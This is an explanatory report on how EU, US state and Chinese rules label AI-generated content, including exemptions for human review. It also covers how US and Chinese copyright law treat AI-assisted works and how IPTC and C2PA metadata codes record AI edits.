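Suppose a chatbot writes an article about a town council's budget from the council's minutes. An editor checks every figure against the minutes, calls the treasurer and corrects one mistake. The newspaper is legally responsible for the article, so the article needs no label, although the chatbot wrote nearly all of it.

If a reporter writes an article herself and the newspaper's website adds a three-sentence AI summary that nobody reads before publication, the summary needs a label. The European Commission's code of practice lets its signatories label only the part that AI produced, so a newspaper that has signed it need not label the reporter's paragraphs.

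| What happened | Label in the EU? |
|---|---|
| AI wrote the article and an editor checked its substance | No |
| A reporter wrote the article and AI added an unchecked summary | Yes, for the summary |
| AI wrote the article, another AI edited it and a person fixed the grammar | Yes |
| An editor approved the article and AI then rewrote two paragraphs | Yes, unless someone reviews them again |
| An editor approved the article and AI then fixed a typing error | Probably not |

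The table assumes that a publisher holds editorial responsibility in every case.

These results make more sense if the label is meant to warn readers about text that nobody has checked than if it is meant to show where text came from, because the machine-written article carries no AI notice and the mostly human one does. According to the guidelines, the transparency rules are meant both to reduce misinformation and to enable people to recognise AI content. For text, the exemption favours the first purpose.

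### What publishers must write down

Commitment 4 of the code explains how signatories can show that they meet the exemption. Media companies that already follow editorial standards and answer to a regulator or a self-regulatory body can use their existing procedures. Other signatories, such as a bank that publishes market commentary or a charity with a health blog, must have a policy for reviewing text before publication. The policy must give the name, role and contact details of the person or organisation with editorial responsibility. It must also outline the procedures and staff that the signatory devotes to review, in proportion to its size.

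The code does not require a record of each review. Signatories may note how they reviewed a text or what AI contributed to it, but a charity could publish 500 reviewed articles and keep no evidence of any individual review. The law firm William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* advises that organisations will need documented editorial workflows with named responsibility. Such a document describes the publisher's process but doesn't show that an editor followed it for a particular article.

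### Proving that nobody really looked

An authority that doubts a review took place must show that it didn't, without having seen the editor at work. Sometimes the number of articles is enough. If a website publishes 120 AI-written articles of 900 words a day and names one editor, who works eight hours, she has four minutes for each. Reading one at 240 words a minute takes three minutes and 45 seconds, which leaves her 15 seconds to check the facts. But if she handles six articles a day, she has 80 minutes for each, and the authority can't tell from the number of articles how she spent that time.

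The text itself may contain clues about whether a person properly reviewed it. A reference to a study that doesn't exist is strong evidence that no one did, because even a basic fact-check would have found it. A subtle misreading of a real study is much weaker evidence, since human reporters make that mistake too. A word-for-word match between the published article and the chatbot's draft proves little, because a careful editor may find nothing to correct.

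Publishing software often logs when someone opened and approved an article, and an authority could ask for those logs. The authority could also interview staff or act on a complaint from a former employee. At a newspaper, however, the notes that would best prove a thorough check may identify confidential sources, and under the code, Commitment 4 must not affect the protection of those sources.

The guidelines expect publishers to demonstrate compliance. A company that hasn't signed the code should explain its own measures and compare them with the code's, and will probably receive more requests for information. With signatories, authorities will concentrate on whether they have carried out the code's measures. The code mainly asks signatories to produce an editorial policy, but a policy that staff ignore does not satisfy the exemption. A signatory with a well-written policy and careless editors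 could therefore pass a routine inspection, and an authority might discover the problem only after a complaint.

The code encourages signatories to let outsiders report missing labels. Signatories must examine well-supported reports and correct any breach without undue delay. To defend itself, a publisher could keep a one-line note of who checked each article, when, and against which sources.

### Reviewed messages to patients in California

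California wrote a similar exemption into AB 3030, a 2024 law that took effect in January 2025. Clinics, doctors' offices and other health facilities that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. They don't have to do either if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. The law doesn't cover administrative messages such as appointment reminders.

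AB 3030 is clearer than the EU exemption about who may review, because a licence is easier to verify than "relevant knowledge". But it is vaguer about what the reviewer must do, since "read and reviewed" doesn't mention fact-checking. A doctor who skims a draft before sending it has arguably read it, though a regulator could say that skimming isn't reviewing. The law doesn't need a separate condition on responsibility, because providers already answer to a licensing board and can be sued for malpractice.

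### New York's news bill

New York's legislature considered requiring human review of AI news and then dropped the idea. The first version of the FAIR News Act, as the New York State Senate printed it, would have required a human worker with authority to approve, deny or modify AI output to review any news content that AI had created "in whole or in material part". Even after review, a newspaper would have had to label an article that AI had substantially written. An article where AI's part was material but not substantial would have needed only review.

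The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), contains only the labelling requirement. It applies to news media content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI, and requires a conspicuous notice at the top of the page or a spoken one at the start of a recording. "News media" includes weather, sports and entertainment. The attorney general could issue subpoenas and ask a court to stop a violation without proving that it harmed anyone. Penalties would be $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one.

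New York's bill doesn't define "substantially" and exempts only content eligible for copyright registration, which in the United States depends on human authorship. An editor can therefore remove the label only by becoming an author of the text. If she verifies every fact in an AI-written article but changes nothing, New York would probably require a label, while the EU would not. The EU would require one if she rewrote the article in her own words without checking the claims, but New York might not.

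Opponents disagree about how much the exemption weakens the bill. The New York State Broadcasters Association's *NY Legislative Update* suggests that the bill's practical effect may be minimal, because nearly all broadcast content is eligible for copyright. R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), an opinion piece from a free-market think tank, argues that every newsroom would have to settle an uncertain question of copyright law for each article, image and broadcast segment. Both can be right, since a publisher may have to do the copyright analysis to learn that it doesn't need a label. The broadcasters also object that the bill bases liability on the use of AI and not on accuracy, so a station could be liable for a truthful report that it bought from a national news service without knowing that AI had written it. The EU exemption would address the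 objection about the use of AI if the station had checked the report.

The bill passed the Senate 53 to 7 and the Assembly 130 to 1 (The Post-Journal, *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to sign or veto it (Ethics and Journalism Initiative, *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists*, 2026), and she had not yet decided in October. If she signs, it will take effect 60 days later.

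Governor Hochul's decision on another AI bill may indicate how she will treat the news bill. In November she vetoed a requirement that AI platforms warn users about possible inaccuracies, saying that it applied one approach to every system regardless of context and might raise constitutional problems (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). The constitutional objection is at least as strong for the news bill, which regulates the press directly. But the news bill applies to a narrower group of companies, and unions for journalists, writers and actors support it.

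China's labelling rules offer no exemption for human review.

### How well people check AI drafts

These exemptions assume that a person who reads an AI draft will notice what is wrong with it. Much of the direct evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can plant an error and see whether a doctor finds it.

In 2025 Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors a simulated inbox of 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Most of the doctors missed each error, and they sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. Under AB 3030, a doctor who had read one of these faulty drafts could have sent it without a disclaimer. The study was small, and doctors may take more care with real patients. They may also take less care after approving many good drafts in a row, because they have little reason to expect a bad one.

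Training doesn't remove the problem. In another 2025 study, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI. Each worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers put deliberate errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for the group with sound advice. The experiment tested whether doctors relied on bad advice, a task related to editing a draft but not the same.

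A reviewer can also correct a draft and still keep its approach. In 2024 Chen and colleagues asked six radiation oncologists to answer simulated questions from cancer patients, sometimes unaided and sometimes by editing a draft from GPT-4. The edited answers were closer in content to the drafts than to the answers the doctors wrote by themselves. In about 7% of their assessments, the oncologists judged that sending the draft unedited could cause severe harm. Review is worth having if it catches some of those cases, but the edited answer still isn't the one the doctor would have written alone.

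Newspaper editing differs from this work in ways that could matter. An editor can search for a quotation or telephone a source, whereas the doctors were mostly judging whether a plausible reply suited the patient. So it is sensible for the EU to insist on fact-checking, which makes the reviewer trace each claim instead of just reading the text. But tracing the claims in a 900-word column may take an hour, and a newspaper that uses AI to save time will be tempted to skip it.

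### Accountability, press freedom and origin

Defenders of the exemption can accept that reviewers miss errors, because their argument rests mainly on who is responsible for the errors that remain. If the health column gives a dangerous dose, an injured reader can find the publisher, demand a correction and perhaps sue. Unlike an anonymous website, the publisher therefore has a reason to check the column. A label warns the reader but doesn't give her anyone to hold to account.

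A newspaper is usually legally responsible for what it prints, whether or not anyone reviewed it, and labelling the column would not reduce that responsibility. Accountability alone therefore can't explain why a reviewed column should go unlabelled. The argument also depends on the claim that a label would mislead readers by making them distrust facts that a competent person has confirmed.

The press-freedom argument does not depend on how good the reviewing is. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, an American legal aid organisation for journalists, told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that New York's bill would force news organisations to adopt the government's preferred message about one technology. He also warned that injunctions could open the way to political censorship. The EU exemption avoids much of this for any newsroom that does its own checking.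 The code also protects press freedom by not requiring a record of each review, because an authority with access to those records could see how editors handled a story about the government. However, the lack of a required record also protects publishers who only pretend to check.

The exemption does least for readers who want to know who wrote a text even if it is accurate. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, the main American journalists' union, supports the New York bill because newsrooms can change or ignore their own AI guidelines whenever they like. EU readers face a similar problem because they have to trust that the newspaper reviewed the text, and the law doesn't require it to tell them that the text was AI-generated.

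## Copyright law: how much a human must have made

American copyright covers only what a human author has contributed. If an editor checked an AI-written article and changed nothing, nobody would own the copyright in its wording, because checking facts adds no expression of her own. In the EU, the same check can exempt her newspaper from labeling the article as AI-generated.

The share a human must have made can be small. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), the Supreme Court required only that an author create a work independently and with a minimal degree of creativity. Copyright does not protect facts, ideas or effort alone. A journalist who spends a week finding out how heat affects sleep holds copyright in her sentences about it, but not in her findings.

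### What applicants have to declare

Copyright begins when someone creates a work. Registration is optional, but a certificate helps in court because it creates a presumption that the copyright is valid. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) requires applicants to describe the human contribution and, in a separate field of the form, exclude any AI-generated content that is more than *de minimis*, a legal term for something too trivial to matter.

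The Office sets no word count above which AI text must be excluded. The closest comparison it offers is to brief quotations and short phrases, which applicants may take from earlier works without mentioning them. By that standard, the newspaper would probably need to exclude the health column's 60-word summary and the AI's wording in the two rewritten paragraphs if it registered the column. It could claim the text and exclude "summary and parts of two paragraphs generated by artificial intelligence". The Office doesn't ask for a list of tools or for exact proportions. Applicants may not name an AI system as a co-author just because they used it.

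The U.S. Copyright Office receives about half a million applications a year and depends on applicants' honesty, since a finished page seldom shows how someone made it. It can cancel a registration if it learns that the application left out something important. A court can disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the Office would have refused the application had it known the truth.

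### Why prompts are not enough

The U.S. Copyright Office set out its reasoning most fully in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025), after receiving more than 10,000 public comments. The report distinguishes AI that helps a person express something from AI that makes the expressive choices. The same tool can do either, depending on how someone uses it. A journalist's rights in her article stay the same if a chatbot corrects her commas, but she has no rights in the wording of a summary it writes for her.

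A writer can also brainstorm or outline with AI without losing any copyright, as long as she doesn't copy the output into her work. In the autocomplete experiments, suggestions changed which topics people wrote about, but that doesn't affect their copyright, because copyright doesn't protect ideas such as topics.

The Office concluded that prompts alone don't make a user the author of the output, at least with "current generally available technology". A prompt conveys ideas, and the AI system determines how they are expressed. American courts had already drawn a similar line in disputes between people, holding that a woman who told programmers what her company's software should do was not an author of the program. The person giving instructions is the author only if the other party does no more than "rote or mechanical transcription". One court found this where a man gave a printer exact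 directions for combining a set of maps.

To show that AI systems do more than transcribe prompts, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a photo of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt also listed more than a dozen terms for weather, lighting and focus. Gemini produced the cat and the pipe but left out the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt. It filled in the cat's colouring, pose and expression, which the prompt hadn't specified, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, Gemini produced a very different cat.

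In the Office's view, revising the prompt doesn't change the legal result, because each new attempt is another roll of the dice and choosing the best of several outputs is not in itself a creative act. The 2023 guidance applies the same reasoning to text. If someone asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the system decides the rhymes, the structure and the words in each line.

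### Registrations that show the line

A person can still hold copyright in part of a work that contains AI output. The copyright may cover her own material that remains visible in the output, her creative selection and arrangement of AI-generated pieces, or the changes she makes afterwards.

The artist Kris Kashtanova has tested two of these routes. Kashtanova wrote a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, made its pictures with the image generator Midjourney, and registered it without disclosing the AI. The Office cancelled that registration in February 2023 and issued a narrower one. According to Knowing Machines' *Registration of “Zarya of the Dawn”*, the new certificate covers the text and the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the text and AI artwork, but not the individual images. A rival publisher therefore couldn't reprint the pages, but the registration gives Kashtanova no basis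 for stopping someone who copies a single picture.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Copyright Office* quotes long extracts from the letter in which the Office explained its view of the pictures. Kashtanova had described entering hundreds or thousands of prompts. The Office didn't doubt the effort, but compared Kashtanova to a client who gives an illustrator general directions, or to someone who types the same words into an image search engine.

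For *Rose Enigma*, which the Office registered a month later, Kashtanova hand-drew a mask surrounded by roses, then gave the drawing to an AI system with a short prompt for a photorealistic cyborg woman. The registration covers only the parts of the drawing that are "clearly perceptible" in the result and separable from the rest. These include the outline of the mask, the positions of the nose, mouth and cheekbones, the arrangement of stems and rosebuds, and four leaves. Kashtanova gave up any claim to what the AI had added, such as the lifelike lips and the shadows behind the head.

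Supplying one's own picture doesn't guarantee protection. In December 2023 the Office's Review Board refused to register *Suryast*, an image the applicant made by asking an AI system to apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to the applicant's own photograph. The photograph was no longer clearly visible in the output, so there was no human part to register.

The Office has also registered an image made entirely of AI-generated pieces. To make *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, Kent Keirsey, the head of the software company Invoke, generated a picture and then repeatedly marked small areas of it and regenerated them. The registration, from early 2025, covers his selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI material, but not the material itself. This is consistent with Part 2 of the Office's report, where the Office accepted that tools for editing one region at a time, unlike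 prompts alone, can let a user control individual elements. Whether the edits are creative enough for copyright depends on the case.

The Copyright Office generally won't register a combination of only two or three elements, so if AI had written the whole health column, the newspaper couldn't expect protection just for placing it beneath a summary and beside a photo.

### Thaler and Allen

Stephen Thaler asked the US Copyright Office to register an image that he said a computer had made autonomously, and listed his AI system, the "Creativity Machine", as its author. The Office refused, and a federal court upheld the refusal in 2023. In March 2025 the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit agreed, holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author "in the first instance". The judges pointed to provisions that make sense only for people, such as the rule that copyright usually lasts until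 70 years after the author's death. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*).

Thaler's case was easy because he claimed no creative role in making the picture. In *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), the law firm Faegre Drinker looks instead to *Allen v. Perlmutter* for guidance on how much a person must do.

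Jason Allen won a digital art prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how he made it. He entered prompts in Midjourney at least 624 times, getting four images each time, and asked for variations on one he liked. He then chose a result, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software.

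Allen's application didn't mention AI, but the Office had seen the press coverage. When the examiner asked for his prompts, Allen gave only a general description, with headings such as subject, tone, colour and composition. He said revealing the prompts would be like explaining a magic trick. The examiner accepted that Allen had added some creative work of his own and offered to consider registering that part if he excluded the Midjourney image. Allen wanted to register the whole picture, so the Office refused his application and then rejected two requests to reconsider.

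Allen sued in September 2024 and asked the court for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, in August 2025. The government replied with its own request in January 2026. The case was still open on 7 July 2026, when Romano Law reported on it in *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). Even if Allen wins, he may not get a registration straight away, because the government argues that the court could only send the application back to the Office for reconsideration.

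### The case for the prompter

Allen's supporters think the Office undervalues detailed prompting. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that a person should count as the author if her instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect her original conception. Many arguments compare prompting to photography, which the Supreme Court accepted as authorship in 1884 even though a machine forms the image. In a letter quoted in Patently-O's *Copyright and AI* (2023), Kashtanova's lawyer likened the artist's choices to a photographer's choice of subject, time of day and angle, and added that Kashtanova had put in more creative effort than many photographers do.

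Allen also relied on the picture's quality. In his motion, quoted in IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), he pointed out that it "literally won a state art competition". The Office answers that it never called the picture unoriginal and that artistic merit has no bearing on who made it.

On photography, the Copyright Office points out that the photographer in the 1884 case posed his subject, chose the costume and arranged the light. Photographers don't own everything in the frame. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures* (2013), an appeals court held that a photographer had no claim to the way a father was carrying his daughter or to the clothes they wore. Some commenters mentioned Jackson Pollock, who couldn't predict where every drop of paint would land. The Office replied that Pollock chose the colours, the layers and the placement, and made the movements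 himself. It argues that authors can leave something to chance if they control how the idea becomes a picture.

This argument works well against a claim over a whole image, but less well against a claim over the particular things a prompt specified. "Soft lighting" is plainly an idea, but a page of instructions about where each figure stands, what she wears and which way she faces is harder to dismiss, and the Office concedes that very detailed prompts could contain expressive elements. The test with the cat doesn't settle the matter, because most of that prompt consisted of stock phrases such as "sharp focus", so the result doesn't show how much a more detailed one would leave open.

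In a footnote, the government says that Allen's case doesn't concern systems released since early 2025, which let users revise an image in plain English. With Midjourney as it was in 2022, Allen could only accept a whole picture or try again. A user who can keep a picture and request one change to it comes closer to the region-by-region control that the Office already accepts. The Office has said that more control could change its conclusion, but that users will have less control if systems increasingly rewrite their prompts.

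The dispute matters less for writers, because a text prompt and a text output are in the same medium. If the journalist gives a chatbot 700 words of notes in full sentences and gets back a 900-word column, she holds the copyright in any of her sentences that remain, just as Kashtanova does in the drawing that remains visible in *Rose Enigma*. A detailed description of the column she wanted would not give her copyright in the chatbot's sentences.

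### China: prompts can count, if there is a record

In *Li v. Liu*, the Beijing Internet Court reached nearly the opposite result on prompts in November 2023. It held that Li was the author of an image he had made with the generator Stable Diffusion, and that he owned the copyright. Like the American courts, it started from the rule that an author must be human, but it found that his selection of over 150 prompts and his later adjustments reflected his own "intellectual achievements" and personal expression. Allen entered at least four times as many prompts, and the US Copyright Office treated the number as evidence that he lacked control.

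The Beijing court treats repeated changes to the instructions as evidence that a person is shaping the picture, while the Office sees a person waiting for the machine to produce something acceptable. Japanese guidelines from 2024 are closer to the Chinese view, since they treat the content of the prompts, the number of attempts and the choice among outputs as relevant. South Korea's guidance is closer to the American view and limits protection to the parts that a person has changed.

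*Li v. Liu* doesn't bind other Chinese courts, and later courts have both granted and refused protection. In a case publicised in March 2025, a court in Changshu protected a picture of a heart-shaped balloon on a river, whose designer had revised his prompts in Midjourney and then altered the image in Photoshop. A court in nearby Zhangjiagang refused to protect AI-generated pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair, because the designer could neither produce records of how she had made them nor generate them again. The Beijing Internet Court itself rejected a claim in 2025 when the claimant offered a later re-enactment of the process instead of the original records.

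Chinese courts accept more kinds of contribution than the US Copyright Office does, but a claimant has to prove them with logs, drafts or successive versions. Allen, who kept his prompts secret, might have lost in China too. A journalist who wanted Chinese copyright in a paragraph she had prompted a chatbot to write would need to save the conversation. China's labelling rules apply separately, so a court could recognise Li as the author of his image and the image could still need a label as AI-generated content.

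### One column, two answers

The result for the health column would also differ between copyright law and labelling law. The table applies American copyright law and the EU's labelling rule to the column's parts, assuming no editor has reviewed the text.

| Part of the column | Does US copyright cover it? | Does the EU require a label? |
|---|---|---|
| Her own paragraphs, with AI grammar corrections | Yes | No |
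| Two paragraphs that the chatbot rewrote | Only where her expression survives | Yes |
| The 60-word AI summary | No | Yes |
| The photo without the passer-by | Yes, apart from the patch that AI filled in | Only if the edit would mislead readers |

In the United States, the column as a whole is a human-authored work, because AI passages inside a larger human work don't affect protection for the rest. In the EU, the same column contains AI-generated or manipulated text, which needs a label unless an editor checks the facts and the newspaper takes responsibility for it. Neither step changes the column's copyright status.

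Copyright law and labelling rules draw the line differently because they serve different people. Copyright encourages authors to create by giving them an exclusive right, so a court has to determine what the author made and can leave the rest free for others to copy. A little human creativity is enough for some protection. Labelling rules serve readers, to whom a small amount of AI content can matter regardless of who owns the rest.

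Most EU member states take the view that AI content can qualify for copyright only if the human input was significant. Under the European Commission's guidelines, labelling a deep fake doesn't in itself affect its copyright status, so a newspaper can label a picture and still sue anyone who copies the part a human made.

New York's news bill would exempt content that is eligible for copyright registration from its AI disclosure requirement. But the Copyright Office registered *Zarya of the Dawn* as a work although AI had generated its pictures, so eligibility is a poor measure of how much of a work people made. An article could qualify because a reporter wrote a third of it, and readers would not be told that AI wrote the rest.

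## Metadata codes for human, edited and AI-made content

Many disputes over labelling and copyright depend on what a person did and what an AI system did, which a finished file seldom shows. Two industry standards let software record this in the file. IPTC, the news industry's metadata body, maintains a list of codes for where a picture, recording or text came from. C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies, designed a signed record that can hold those codes and a list of edits. China's mandatory metadata has no entry for how much of the work AI did.

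### The IPTC codes

These are the codes in IPTC's *Digital Source Type* that matter most for the line between AI-assisted and AI-generated content.

| Code | IPTC's name for it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| digitalCapture | Digital capture sampled from real life | A photo or recording straight from a device |
| humanEdits | Human-edited media | Changes people make with non-generative tools |
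| algorithmicallyEnhanced | Algorithmically-altered media | Sharpening, noise reduction and other changes that leave the main content alone |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Edited using Generative AI | Additions, corrections and enhancements by a generative model |
| compositeSynthetic | Composite including generative AI elements | A mix of elements, at least one of them from generative AI |
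| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | Created using Generative AI | Media that a trained AI model produced |

The choice of code depends mostly on the tool. If a retoucher paints the passer-by out of the health column's photo by hand, the right code is humanEdits, but if a generative tool removes him, it is the code for editing with generative AI, even if the two pictures look identical. According to IPTC's *New Digital Source Type term added to support inpainting*, IPTC created that code in July 2023 because its existing term for synthetic composites was too vague for AI tools that fill in part of a picture or extend its edges.

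None of the codes for generative AI sets a minimum size for an edit, so a tool that uses generative AI to remove a speck of dust should write the same code as one that uses it to replace the whole sky. IPTC once had a code for "minor" human edits, such as retouching a magazine photo, but in September 2024 it replaced that code with humanEdits, which has no size limit either.

Noise reduction is harder to classify. IPTC lists it as an example of algorithmic enhancement, but a noise filter built on a generative model also fits the definition of an edit using generative AI. The EU exempts noise reduction from marking regardless of the software used.

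### How a C2PA manifest works

C2PA calls its signed record a manifest. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) explains how to apply the current specification, version 2.4, to AI content. The program that saves a picture writes a set of statements about it, including a list of actions. It also computes a hash, a short string of characters that would no longer match if anyone altered the picture. It then signs the statements and the hash with a private key. Other software can check who signed the manifest and whether the manifest or the picture has changed since.

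The signature doesn't show that the statements are true. If a photo tool leaves an AI edit out of the list, its signature on the incomplete manifest is still valid. According to Google's *actions assertion.proto* (2026), part of the company's code for handling manifests, version 2.4 also requires a manifest to indicate whether its list of actions is complete, but the same tool supplies that information.

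Every list starts with "created" for a new file or "opened" for an existing one. An "opened" action points to the earlier version and its manifest, so a file can contain a chain of signed records. If the earlier version had no manifest, checking software reports its origin as unknown but doesn't reject the file.

Later entries describe particular operations, such as cropping. *s2pa 0.1.0*, a programming library for the standard, uses "edited" for actions that affect the "editorial" meaning of the content, and has a separate action for changes to tone and saturation. This resembles the EU's test of meaning, but the maker of the editing software applies it to each tool before anyone opens a picture.

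### The passer-by, step by step

Suppose the newspaper's photographer uses a camera that supports C2PA, and so does every program the photo passes through.

| Step | Main actions in the manifest | IPTC code | Who decides which code to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| The photographer takes the picture | Created | digitalCapture | The camera's maker |
| The photo desk crops and brightens it | Opened, cropped, colour adjustments | humanEdits | The editing program's maker |
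| A non-generative filter sharpens it | Opened, enhanced | algorithmicallyEnhanced | The filter's maker |
| An AI tool removes the passer-by | Opened, edited | compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | The AI tool's maker |
| The web desk shrinks it | Opened, resized | None needed | The publishing system's maker |

If the photographer used a phone that merges several exposures into one picture, the code in the first row would be computationalCapture.

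C2PA's guide has an example almost identical to the fourth step. An AI tool removes a tree from the background of a photo, and the manifest records the time, the tool, the code for editing with generative AI and a rectangle of 415 by 390 pixels where the tree stood. A viewing program could draw a box around that area. C2PA recommends recording the region when a tool can do so, but accepts a manifest without it.

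The photo editor chooses the tool, but the tool's maker has already decided which metadata code it writes. The code is the same whether the picture runs beside a column on sleep or a report on a curfew.

An editor could note in the file that the passer-by had nothing to do with the story. However, *Writing assertions and actions*, a Content Authenticity Initiative guide for developers, recommends treating anything a person types as "gathered" information, which means the signer doesn't vouch for it.

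The standard also has optional fields for AI content, including one for the level of human oversight. C2PA's example value for that field is "prompt_guided". A program can detect that someone typed a prompt, but not whether an editor later fact-checked the result, so the field would do little to prove the human review that exempts EU publishers from labelling text.

Other fields can hold the prompts, reference images and settings that produced a picture. The butterfly chair designer who lost her case in Zhangjiagang lacked such records. C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal data and advises developers to get the prompt writer's consent before storing them in the file.

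### Where the codes mislead

C2PA's own examples use the codes inconsistently. In one, an AI tool enhances an existing picture, and the action has the code for media created using generative AI, which the same guide defines as work made entirely by a model, without existing media as a primary input. In another, AI removes a tree, and the action has the code for an edit. Software makers will probably be inconsistent too, and a platform that reads only the codes could treat an enhanced photograph as wholly AI-made.

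A small AI edit can also determine how a whole file is described. When IPTC's codes appear in ordinary photo metadata, a single value normally describes the entire image. If a photographer spent two hours retouching a portrait by hand and ten seconds removing a stray hair with AI, the file would be coded as edited using generative AI. Google Search has read that code from image files since July 2024, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Extracts Composite Images With Trained Algorithmic Media Types* (2024). In Content Credentials, by contrast, codes on individual actions let one file distinguish a human original from a later AI edit, according to C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026).

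### Meta's "Made with AI" label

In May 2024, Meta began turning these codes into a public notice, labelling posts "Made with AI" based partly on industry-standard signals in the files. Photographers soon complained that the label was appearing on their own pictures. According to Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*, the photography site PetaPixel found in tests that using Photoshop's generative fill on a "tiny speck" was enough to trigger the label.

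Meta acknowledged that retouching tools had added the signals to pictures with only minor changes. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, Meta's own account of the episode, describes how the company changed the wording to "AI info" to cover content made or edited with AI. The new wording was more accurate, but PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) noted that the July change didn't affect which pictures got the label. A lightly retouched photograph still got the same notice as a fully generated one.

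Meta now puts "AI info" on the post itself if the signals show that AI created the content. If they show that AI modified it, viewers have to open the post's options menu to find out. Users can also label their own posts, and in some cases must.

The current rule deals with the photographers' complaint, but it would also move the labels on some deceptive edits into the menu. If someone used generative fill to put a minister into a real crowd photo, the signal would indicate a modification and the post might have no visible label, while a wholly AI-generated picture of a dragon would have one. The rule depends on how a picture was made, which is a poor guide to whether it will fool anyone.

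Meta has a different threshold for advertisements. It puts "AI info" on images that advertisers create or "significantly" edit with Meta's own generative tools, but its rule for other companies' tools covers images "created or edited", without the word "significantly". A plausible reason is that Meta can see how much its own tools changed an image, while a file from another company's tool may contain only a metadata code.

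### How many tools and platforms keep the marks

Meta can read these signals only if AI tools write them and the files keep them. *What Counts as AI-Generated?*, a newsletter article from early 2026, reports an academic audit of 50 generative AI systems, only eight of which had invisible watermarks. Several providers that had adopted C2PA used it inconsistently across their products. The audit took place before the EU's marking rule applied, so it is evidence of what companies did without that obligation. The number of systems with watermarks may well have risen since August.

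The same article reports that most social media platforms still removed embedded metadata when users uploaded files. Taking a screenshot also loses the metadata, because it creates a new file. A picture without a manifest could therefore be an untouched photograph from an older camera or an AI image that has passed through a social network.

In February 2026, researchers at Microsoft, a founding member of C2PA, reportedly found that no single method could reliably tell AI-generated media from authentic media at scale. They also described attacks that make real content look synthetic. For example, someone who wanted to discredit a genuine photo of a protest could run it through an AI tool that changed a few pixels of sky. The file's metadata would then correctly show an AI edit, and people who saw only that notice might dismiss the whole photo.

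The number of organisations that support the standard is a weak measure of how many uploaded pictures still have a manifest when somebody looks at them. C2PA reports more than 500 members and over 6,000 affiliates, and it announced in July 2026 that TikTok had joined its steering committee.

Signatories to the EU's code of practice must keep existing metadata marks, as far as technically feasible, when someone feeds marked content into their AI systems, and their terms must forbid users from deliberately removing the marks. These commitments bind providers of AI systems, so they don't cover a social network that only hosts photos. California's rule for large platforms, which starts in January 2027, gives them a reason to stop discarding the metadata.

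### Plain text

Text is much harder to mark than photographs because people usually copy and paste it, which leaves the metadata behind. The European Commission's code normally requires two layers of marking, but only one, a watermark, for free-form text, because such text "cannot transport metadata".

A file's metadata can record which passages AI wrote. C2PA's guide shows a PDF whose manifest identifies paragraphs 3 to 5 of one section as written by an AI writing assistant. A word processor could similarly mark the health column's 60-word summary separately from the journalist's own paragraphs. That would be more precise than the EU's marking rule, which can treat the whole column as synthetic, but text copied out of the file would lose the record.

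In February, C2PA (2026) announced version 2.3 of the specification, which extended manifests to plain text documents. This helps with documents that stay intact, such as archived transcripts. It helps less with quoted passages, because the hash was computed from the whole document. A reader who copies one paragraph can't use the hash to check it, even if the manifest is copied too. Correcting a single word also breaks the match unless the editor's software writes a new manifest.

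The codes fit text awkwardly. If a chatbot fixes a comma in a Word file, IPTC's definition points to "Edited using Generative AI", because a generative model made the correction. A traditional spellchecker could make the same correction without calling for that code.

### Matching the codes to the EU's terms

The EU code of practice requires signed metadata that records whether content is AI-generated or manipulated. IPTC (2026) argues that C2PA is the only technology that meets the criteria, although the code doesn't name it. IPTC has an interest in that reading because C2PA uses IPTC's vocabulary, but C2PA does offer the digital signature, timestamp and evidence of tampering that the code asks for. Companies may use other techniques if they can prove that these work at least as well.

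IPTC also interprets the code's encouragement of "richer metadata" as support for publishers who want to add their own information to C2PA manifests. The AI Act requires marking to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, but IPTC believes no technical solution yet meets all four conditions.

A comparison of the definitions suggests the following match.

| IPTC code | Nearest EU term | Where they differ |
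|---|---|---|
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | Generated | The EU doesn't require marks on some outputs, such as short captions |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Manipulated | The code also covers edits that the EU exempts |
| compositeSynthetic | Mixed content, which counts as synthetic | The code can describe a collage that a person assembled by hand |
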